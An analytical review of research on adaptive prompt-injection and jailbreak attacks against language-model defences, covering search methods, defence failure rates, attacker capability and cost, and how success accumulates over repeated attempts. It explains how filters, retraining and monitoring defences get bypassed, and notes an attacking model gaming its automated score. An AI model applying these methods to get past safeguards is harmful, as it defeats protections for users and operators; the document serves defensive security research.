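Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, which block text that looks like an attack.

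The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text probably contains other instructions. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action was probably prompted by the material it read, not by the user.

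### Four kinds of search

In all the attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes attempts, scores the results and uses the most promising attempts to improve the next ones. The four kinds of search differ mainly in who or what proposes the attempts.

A gradient search uses the model's weights to calculate which changes to the input should help the attack, as in the attacks on image classifiers. Text is harder to attack this way because a word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can. One standard version takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to adjust a short string of text. Nasr and colleagues found such methods unreliable and used one only against RPO.

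In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposed an attack, received the target's response and a score, and tried again. It did this five times per session. Over many sessions, training made the more successful kinds of attack more likely. The model also received each paper's explanation of how its defence worked.

The third method resembles breeding. The program keeps a pool of past attempts and gives some of them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes eight new variations. Another model rates each result from 1 to 10, so that near misses score higher than complete failures.

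The fourth method was to ask people. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers tested each defence with whichever methods seemed most likely to break it, rather than with every method, because a defence that fails against even one is not robust.

### What the attacks achieved

Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an AI agent handles things like email, chat and travel bookings while an attacker plants instructions in what the agent reads. Each cell of the table gives the share of scenarios in which a fixed attack succeeded, followed by the share in which the breeding search succeeded within 800 queries.

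| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MetaSecAlign | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 5% → 96% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 4% → 99% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 6% → 94% | 0% → 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 4% → 95% | 0% → 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 4% → 82% | 0% → 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 64% | 0% → 49% |
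| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 84% | 0% → 71% |

MetaSecAlign is a version of the Llama 3.3 70B model that its developers retrained to ignore injected instructions. They had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, whereas the search succeeded 96% of the time. For the two prompting defences, Nasr and colleagues give success rates "as low as 1%" for fixed attacks and above 95% for adaptive ones. The 1% overstates Spotlighting's effect, however, because it was measured on a model that already resisted fixed attacks. On Gemini, the fixed attack worked in 28% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 30% without it.

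The other four defences did no better. Reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, on all of them against Circuit Breakers, and in every test against StruQ. It also got past Data Sentinel every time, and the model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would.

PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but adding it cut the share of legitimate AgentDojo tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, and a filter that blocks so much will stop some attacks by chance.

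GPT-5 Mini was the most resistant model. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, which fits the results for the other models, but Spotlighting cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Some of that drop could be chance, because they ran the search only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs. They believe a bigger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not try one.

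Automated scores can also mislead the attacker. In the StruQ tests, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times. This exploited a quirk of language models and was poor evidence of how well the defence worked. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

### People against automated search

People and the breeding search attempted the same 29 AgentDojo scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. In image recognition, by contrast, simple programs had found attacks far more reliably than any human.

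The comparison favours people more than it appears to, because it counts a crowd as a single attacker and gives the search only one run. Three people each attempted all 29 scenarios alone. The best of them succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and the search did better than the other two.

Most individual submissions failed, so the success rate per submission is far lower than the rate per scenario. In the MELON challenge, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, compared with 11.1% without MELON. For GPT-5 behind the Protect AI filter, the rate per submission appears as 0.0%, either because fewer than one in 2,000 submissions succeeded or because that pairing was not among the 29 scenarios.

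The success rates per submission are also a poor way to compare defences. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard on and 9.3% with it off. A filter is unlikely to help an attacker that much. The gap may instead reflect who submitted and how often, since skilled and unskilled people submitted as often as they liked and some may have sent the same text repeatedly.

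### Were the attackers too strong?

Nasr and colleagues put no practical limit on the attacker's computing power, although a real attacker has a budget. They explain that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computing needed to break it, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more computing than anyone has, whereas an attacker can buy a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

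That standard is reasonable for a defence that claims to solve the problem, but less useful to a company that only wants attacks to cost more than they earn. In any case, the breeding search was limited to 800 queries and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, so it did not need a huge number of them to succeed.

A more serious objection is that real attackers may get less feedback than the search did. When the researchers attacked the filters, the search received each filter's confidence score, but someone who hides instructions in an email may never find out what happened to it. Nasr and colleagues reply that human attackers succeeded with limited information and without knowing which defence, if any, they faced. But those attackers could watch the agent's reasoning and actions live, which is more than the sender of an email can see. The MELON results are better evidence. On Llama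 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about the defence, and in 95% when given details of how MELON worked.

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested how much feedback helps an attacker. They had one language model try to jailbreak another, with ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. Against an undefended Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the attacker succeeded on 72 requests when it could read the replies and on 70 when it learned only that each attempt had failed. Against the strongest defence they tried, it succeeded on 48 and 41 respectively. A fixed set of prompts had succeeded on 33 requests without the defence and 11 with it. Most of the attacker's advantage over the fixed prompts therefore came from trying again with different wording,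 and hiding the replies removed little of it.

The same result makes it harder to say what counts as an "adaptive" attacker. An attacker that gets ten varied attempts will beat one that gets a single attempt, even if it learns almost nothing from them. Repeated attempts and learning are both real threats, but they call for different responses because a developer can limit an attacker's attempts more easily than its ingenuity.

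### Do several defences work better than one?

Nasr and colleagues mostly attacked defences one at a time, though a sensible developer would combine them. They reply that their attacks still got through when they combined several filters, and that filters are still worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers. Their table supports the first point, since the search succeeded in 64% to 95% of scenarios against MetaSecAlign combined with a filter.

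Bayoumi and colleagues got better results by combining defences. Their layered defence adds markers and a safety reminder to the prompt, then has the model reread its own answer in a fresh context and withhold it if it looks harmful. The table shows the share of 300 harmful requests on which the attacker succeeded against this defence and simpler ones.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama 8B, fixed prompts | Llama 8B, ten attempts |
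|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Adding a second prompt defence to the first hardly helped on Qwen, where 73% of the requests that got past Spotlighting also got past the reminder. Both defences rely on the model obeying an extra instruction while it reads the attacker's text. The check on the answer doesn't have this problem because it leaves out the attacker's prompt. But the layered defence refused more of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

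The Llama columns show that fixed test scores can be a poor basis for choosing a defence. Spotlighting and the reminder did equally well against fixed prompts, but an attacker given ten attempts beat Spotlighting nearly twice as often as it beat the reminder.

In their AgentDojo tests, Nasr and colleagues also excluded systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material, so that injected text cannot add new steps. They did so because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and they noted that such systems can do fewer kinds of task. Their results are therefore not evidence against this approach.

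### Newer models

Models released since then have become very good at resisting familiar tricks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Five models from different companies judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four rated the answer harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
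|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row counts attempts, and each request was tried in six disguises. The disguises therefore worked on at most 1.0% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5, assuming every success involved a different request. The tree search, in which an attacking model develops several lines of attempts and drops the weak ones, did far better against both models.

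These rates are much lower than those of Nasr and colleagues, which often reached 90% or more. The newer models may be more robust, but the search also went only three levels deep and the judging was strict. It is not possible to tell from the study which of these explains the lower rates.

Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording, with no second try, worked almost as often as the full search, so the model does not fit a simple contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks. Fable 5.1 was also easier to jailbreak than its predecessor, but Franco used a newer attacking model against it, which may explain part of the difference.

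### Agents that use tools and the web

Tests of AI agents in 2026 mostly repeated the earlier pattern, in which defences that stopped fixed attacks did worse against adapted ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a cheaper adaptive test for prompt injection. On GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28% of adapted ones succeeded. Of five defences that had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks, only Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent can make, remained effective against adapted ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had all done well on fixed tests.

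*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for agents that browse websites. The attack pages contained ordinary-looking pop-ups whose buttons led somewhere harmful. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to revise a page. The revised pages got the agent to complete the harmful action in about 92% of runs, averaged over the defences.

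That average makes adaptation look more important than it was, because most of the defences had already failed against the original pages. For example, the original pages succeeded in 92.0% of runs against an undefended agent that worked from screenshots, and in 91.5% with a detector called WARD-2B. Adaptation mattered against the few defences that had worked:

| Defence of the screenshot agent | Original pages | Adapted pages |
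|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% |

SnapGuard had raised nearly all its alarms because the pages looked too plain, so it had been recognising their design and not their purpose.

An attacker may not need to query the target. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had succeeded against one agent and tested them on two others with the same defences, where average success rates ranged from 84% to 95%. Jailbreaks transferred much less well in tests by Bayoumi and colleagues. Only 7% of the prompts that had beaten a defended Qwen worked when tried once on Llama with the same defence. A believable pop-up may work on many agents for the same reason it works on many people, while a jailbreak revised several times for one model may work only on that model.

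### Training on collected attacks

Developers often run an automated attacker against their own agent, collect every injection that works and train the agent to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a more successful attacker often did not provide better training material.

The researchers ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the same small Qwen model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies in three new ways. They repeated this with a Llama model and with two training methods, one that rewards the model for finishing the user's task safely and one that has it imitate safe behaviour.

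The third collection in the table comes from the researchers' own program, PIPETTE. Each figure is the share of 40 test tasks that the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's larger collection | PIPETTE's largest collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reward | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
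| Llama, reward | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In three of the four rows, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. But each task is worth 2.5 points, so only the first row has a gap of more than two tasks. The experiment is decent evidence that training on more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it makes the defence worse. It also compares trained agents only with each other, so it doesn't show that training made any of them worse than before.

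He and colleagues think the attack programs kept finding the same few tricks. Rewarding a program for every success does little to steer it away from a trick that works. Both programs had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, which a program can produce by rephrasing one trick thousands of times. PIPETTE instead sorts successful injections by technique and gives an extra reward for each new one. It produced both the biggest collection and the best defence in all four cases, so size was not the problem. The explanation remains tentative because the collections also differed in other ways, and nobody has compared the judging model's assessments of the techniques with human judgements.

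Similarly, KataGo learned to handle each kind of ring it practised on but not rings in general. A defender needs examples of many kinds of attack, and counting successful attacks does not show how many kinds they include.

Training can also make a model overcautious. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's collection cut the share of ordinary tasks that the Llama agent completed from 40% to 15%. After Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, it stopped all of the original attack pages, but its false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% with one type of agent and 76.7% with the other. They did not report a new attack on the retrained detector, so its perfect score applies only to fixed attacks.

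The complete PIPETTE method, which adds its own training procedure, largely avoided this drawback and did well against attackers that could revise each injection about 250 times. The attackers hijacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on 92.5% of the 40 tasks before training and 10% afterwards. On a larger Qwen model, the rate fell from 70% to 5%.

Those attackers were fairly weak, though. The model writing the injections had 4 billion parameters and no instructions on how to beat PIPETTE. In the same study, it hijacked only 12.5% of tasks on a small Llama model with MetaSecAlign's training, and 17.5% with no defence. Nasr and colleagues had used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the injections and reached 96% and 100% on the larger versions. The agents differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but much of the gap may come from the weaker attacker.

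*RAISED* (2026) reports this problem in testing another defence. The developers attacked the defended model with PISmith, which received no useful signal about which injections were better and so could not improve them. They did not treat this failure as evidence of robustness and limited their claims to fixed attacks.

He and colleagues trained their agents against a single collection gathered from the undefended model. They acknowledge that this cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only after training, and they leave further rounds of attack and defence to future work.

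## How much skill, access and money does an attacker need?

An attacker can draw on four resources: skill at the target's task, skill at finding attacks, access to the target, and compute or the money to buy it. The attack on KataGo lacked only the first. The attacking program was bad at Go, but the people who built it were good at attacking game-playing programs, and some of them had already beaten simulated robots this way. They also had free access to KataGo's network and plenty of compute.

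More of one resource can often make up for a lack of another. Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo with almost no compute, but he is a strong Go player and had records of games in which the attack worked. In the simulated football games that Casper and colleagues studied, attackers that had access to the target's internals needed about a tenth as much training as those that did not.

Skill at a task is harder to separate from skill at attacking with language models than with Go. Being good at Go doesn't make someone good at setting traps for KataGo. But a jailbreak is a piece of writing, so a model that writes and reasons well may also be good at persuading another model to do things it would normally refuse.

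### Do better models make better attackers?

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models try to jailbreak one another across more than 600 attacker-target pairs. All 22 attackers were open models, which anyone can download and modify. The targets also included commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Most models refuse to help with a jailbreak, so the researchers first removed the attacker models' safety training. Each attacker then made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, usually reading the target's replies and revising its approach. The researchers used up to four published methods for each pair of attacker and target and kept the best result. The success rate is the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked.

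The measure of general capability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Targets with higher scores were harder to break, and success fell quickly once a target outscored the strongest attacker.

An attacking model's success correlated more closely with its exam scores in subjects like psychology and philosophy than with its scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may rely on persuasion. The correlation is only weak evidence for this, because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others, and a multiple-choice exam doesn't test persuasion.

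### Reading the scaling curve

A success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line is a poor way to predict it. Panfilov and colleagues instead worked with log-odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

This is zero when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below it. If the attacker's exam score is a and the target's is t, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t),

and the predicted success rate p comes from

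logit(p) = kδ + b.

The number b determines how often an attacker succeeds against an equally capable target, and k determines how strongly the success rate depends on the capability gap between them. The researchers fitted both numbers separately for each target. The predicted success rate forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against the gap.

For example, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 0.41 on the exam, and its fitted values are k = 1.45 and b = −0.43. The strongest attacker, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored 0.62. The gap in logits is 0.49 − (−0.36) = 0.85, so logit(p) is 1.45 × 0.85 − 0.43, or about 0.8, which corresponds to a success rate of 69%.

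The next table gives the same calculation for two weaker attackers and a second target. The values are predictions from the fitted curves, not measured results.

| Attacker | Against Llama 3.1 8B (score 0.41) | Against Qwen 2.5 32B (score 0.56) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (score 0.21) | 14% | 35% |
| Any attacker with the target's own score | 39% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (score 0.62) | 69% | 97% |

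Qwen 2.5 32B is the more capable target, but every attacker in the table does better against it. An attacker with a score of about 0.26 would succeed against it half the time. Attacks succeed less often as the target becomes more capable relative to the attacker, but the gap needed to lower success to a given rate depends on the target's safety training. The researchers treated four early Llama models as exceptions because they were so much harder to break than expected from their scores. Three were from the Llama 2 family, which was cautious enough to refuse some harmless requests.

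Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them. They assigned a human attacker an exam score of 0.898 and used one typical curve, with b = −0.79, for all future targets. On that curve, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on 31% of requests. This is hard to reconcile with their own results. Without the four exceptions, 19 of the 23 targets they list have a positive b, and the median b of 1.23 implies a success rate of 77%. Human attackers may become less effective, but they could remain useful for much longer than the forecast suggests.

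### Attackers trained for one target

None of these attackers had trained against its target. Each had general abilities, a set of instructions and 25 attempts. The Go attacker, by contrast, trained only by playing against versions of KataGo. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve may not hold for a weak model trained to attack.

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained such a model. Their attacker was a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and its main target was GPT-5.6 Terra, a frontier model from OpenAI. It attempted prompt injection in simulated shopping, software and everyday tasks. The attacker never succeeded when they trained it directly against Terra. After they trained it in stages, as Wang and colleagues had done in Go, it succeeded within ten tries in 45% of 560 test cases, and 18% of individual tries succeeded.

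The attacker did best on cases from the software tasks it had trained on, succeeding in 58% of them within ten tries. It still succeeded in 45% of the everyday cases and 32% of the shopping cases, which were new to it. So a small model can learn to beat a target with much greater general ability fairly often. This attacker is the closest parallel to the Go attacker among language models, although the Qwen model could already write fluent text before its training, whereas the Go attacker started from nothing.

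The attack also transferred much better than the one in Go. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded within ten tries in 47% of cases against GPT-6 Luna and worked on five other models it had never trained against. On one of these, Muse Spark 1.2, further training raised the attacker's success rate from 35.5% to 82.3%. Someone who has paid for the training once can therefore use the result against several companies' models, or train it further to attack another model.

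### Capability and defensive effort

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives developers little reason to expect that models will become harder to attack simply by becoming more capable. The institute, a UK government body that tests AI systems, used results from a public competition held in March and April 2025, in which people attacked agents built on 22 frontier models from eight companies (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025).

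The institute compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in attack success. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies says that more capable models tended to be a bit more robust, but that "effort and investment" by developers mattered much more.

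Panfilov and colleagues found a much closer relationship, with an R² of 0.83 after excluding the four exceptions. The two results may differ partly because of the models tested. Their study included some very small models and gave every target the same safety instructions. The competition compared leading models whose developers had put very different amounts of work into defending them, and those differences could easily hide a modest effect of capability.

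The institute also measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many harmful requests. It compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse. The experts took ten minutes to jailbreak the first model, because a publicly known attack still worked on it. They needed a new attack for the second, which took more than seven hours.

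Other comparisons show how much the time an attacker needs depends on what the developer chooses to defend. The times in this table come from the institute's report and Davies's talk.

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies' recent models, both for biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, for other misuse and for biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
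| An open model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The second row is the most informative because the model's capability is the same in both cases. Its developer had added protection specifically against biological misuse, and getting past it took 30 times as long. In the third row, the difference is access. Someone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse and switch off any separate filters, and the developer can't patch a copy on someone else's computer.

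Each of these comparisons involves only one or two models, and the times depend on which attacks the experts already knew. The times are also a poor guide to how long a novice would take. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop the second attack, but a novice could have copied the first one from the internet. By December 2025, the experts had broken every system they had tested, so a strong defence had so far delayed experts and kept out less skilled attackers.

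### The price of a universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures attacks by their price rather than the time they take. The team at FAR AI included Pelrine and Adam Gleave, who had worked on the Go attack. They broke known jailbreaks into 67 components, mostly from public sources, and recombined these into complete attacks. A computer assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced attacker designed another 500.

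The team ran these attacks on four leading models in July 2026, using harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
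| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if any exist |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if any exist |

The first two prices are the team's spending on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 that worked on Grok may be slight variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate that accounts for near-duplicates and the cost of checking that an attack works reliably. It is $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the area, and $307 to $581 for Gemini.

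Those ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. FAR AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every area tested. The technical report contradicts this, since even the expert's attacks included no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower limit. If 0.3% of possible combinations worked on a model, a random sample of 1,000 would contain at least one of them about 95% of the time. The team found none, so the true share is probably smaller, and an attacker searching this way would have to pay for hundreds of failures before succeeding. The share might also be zero, in which case this kind of search would fail no matter how much the attacker spent.

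These prices cover only the fees for using the target model and assume the attacker already has FAR AI's toolkit, which took specialists to build. They also depend heavily on how the attacker searches. Testing each attack on eight requests first, and dropping it if it failed on most, cut the estimated cost of breaking Grok in the chemical area from $719 to $102.

The two columns of results also give an unusually direct measure of how much skill helps in finding attacks. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's attacks were therefore 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. Neither the expert's attacks nor the random ones worked on the other two models.

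Expert and random attacks tended to succeed in the same areas. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently and found no new kinds. But the expert had little chance to find any in this test, because both sets of attacks used the same 67 components.

It also left out adaptive attacks, which the team considered too expensive to run on this scale. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are clearly harder to break than the other two with widely available methods, but the prices don't show what a determined specialist would have to spend. Grok and Gemini may also look harder to break than they are, because the software that judged the answers missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked.

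### How far can AI replace a human expert?

AI systems can now carry out much of an attack. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Automation may not explain the whole gap, since people who know how to automate an attack may also be better attackers. In the AgentDojo tests by Nasr and colleagues, however, a crowd of people beat the automated search.

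Automation has also made attacks cheap to run. Panfilov and colleagues spent about $2,000 on commercial model fees for their entire study, which included more than 150 pairings with commercial targets. Their AI attackers worded the attacks and kept trying, but they followed methods that human experts had invented and used instructions and examples that people had written.

The same division of labour appears in the other studies. Yin and colleagues' small model wrote all the injections itself, but it failed completely until the researchers worked out how to train it. The AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, describes an automated attack that cost only about $330 to run against one leading company's defences and about $210 against another's. But experts took months to develop the attack, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks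 to reproduce it with the institute's help.

Planning an attack without a human expert is harder for an AI system, but models can sometimes do it in tests. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* also describes AIRTBench, a set of 70 challenges in which a model must attack another AI system by itself. The best models solved up to 61% of them in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. But a challenge with a known solution is easier than a well-defended commercial product, and none of these studies shows an AI system inventing a new way past the strongest defences without expert help.

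An attacker with little skill therefore depends heavily on what experts publish. FAR AI removed operational details from its public report, and the institute withheld its attack strings and code. Yin and colleagues released their code, while OpenAI has kept its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and the details of its training private. Once a working tool is public, anyone who can run it benefits from the experts' skill while paying only for the queries, until developers find a defence against it.

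## How likely is an attack to succeed after many attempts?

An attacker who pays only for queries can keep trying after hundreds of failures, and often needs to succeed only once. If a developer reports that 0.2% of attacks on its model succeed, the risk still depends on how many times an attacker can try.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

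P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

When the chance of at least one success is small, it is close to the number of attempts times the chance that each one succeeds (k × p), so doubling the attempts nearly doubles the risk. With more attempts, the risk levels off towards 100%.

| Chance of success per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.0% | 18% | 86% |
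| 3.1% | 38% | 96% | Almost 100% |

At 0.2% per attempt, the attacker's chance passes 50% on the 347th attempt.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Neither is usually true of attacks on AI systems. Some tasks are harder to attack than others, which makes the formula overestimate the risk, and attackers learn from their failures, which makes it underestimate the risk.

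### Why successes cluster

Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, includes a prompt-injection benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes and several AI developers. The benchmark grew out of a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. The July version has 28 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses software tools or operates a computer through its screen. In each, the attacker tries to make the agent do something harmful, such as leak private data. Gray Swan chose 1,130 attacks that had worked on many models.

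The table compares the reported chance of success within 15 attempts with what the formula gives.

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, by the formula | 15 attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

Rounding explains only part of the gap for Opus 5. A rate that rounds to 0.2% could be as low as 0.15%, but even that would give 2.2%.

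The main reason is that the scenarios differ in difficulty. If scenario i has its own success rate pᵢ, the average chance of breaking one of n scenarios within k attempts is

1 − (1/n) Σ (1 − pᵢ)^k.

The average chance of breaking a scenario within a given number of attempts is never higher than the formula gives for the average rate. It is lower whenever the scenarios differ and the attacker has more than one attempt, because breaking the same scenario again doesn't add to the count. Suppose 27 of the 28 scenarios were impossible to break and 5.6% of attempts on the last one succeeded. The average rate would be 0.2%, and the average chance within 15 attempts would be 2.1%, close to what Anthropic reported for Opus 5. Many other patterns would fit the figures equally well.

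Other tests in the same card show the clustering directly, because Anthropic gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. For coding and computer use, the attacker was Shade, an automated program from Gray Swan that had trained on the same scenarios against earlier models. For browsing, professional testers wrote the attacks. These are the results for models that reasoned before acting and had no added safeguards:

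| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken, by the formula | Scenarios broken, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 | 7.03% | 40 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 41 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

In the computer-use test, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Each scenario had 200 attempts, so the success rate in that one was about 7.5%. An attacker who knew to concentrate on it would have had a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. The average success rate across all scenarios, 0.54%, applies to an attacker who cannot choose which scenario to attack.

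An older model did much worse when it operated a computer through its screen. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 without added safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% on the eighth. An attack that succeeded in 11 of 14 scenarios would give the same 78.6%, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios in its later computer-use tests. If the earlier test also had 14, all 200 attempts failed in three of them, even though the model was easy to attack in general. With safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%, which would be eight of 14.

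The Opus 4.6 result is more worrying than the Opus 5 result. Both curves flatten because an attacker breaks the easy scenarios early, and most later attempts target scenarios that may be very hard or impossible for that attacker to break.

### Attackers who improve

A scenario that withstands 200 attempts by one attacker may fall immediately to another. For its September card on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested several models against the existing version of Shade and a new one, which Gray Swan had trained for longer on more varied attacks. Both versions had trained on the 40 coding scenarios used in the test. None of the tested models had safeguards against prompt injection.

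| Model | Older attacker, successful attempts | Newer attacker, successful attempts | Scenarios broken by the newer attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |

Applying the formula to the older attacker's 2.68% success rate against Opus 5 gives a 24% chance of success within ten attempts. The newer attacker usually succeeded on its first attempt. The success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model, so no number of attempts by the older attacker would have revealed how often the newer one succeeds.

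Anthropic regards the newer attacker as a stress test and does not expect real attackers to do as well, because they usually don't know the exact set-up they are attacking and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. Both points are fair, but an attacker can practise on a popular product with their own account before approaching a victim.

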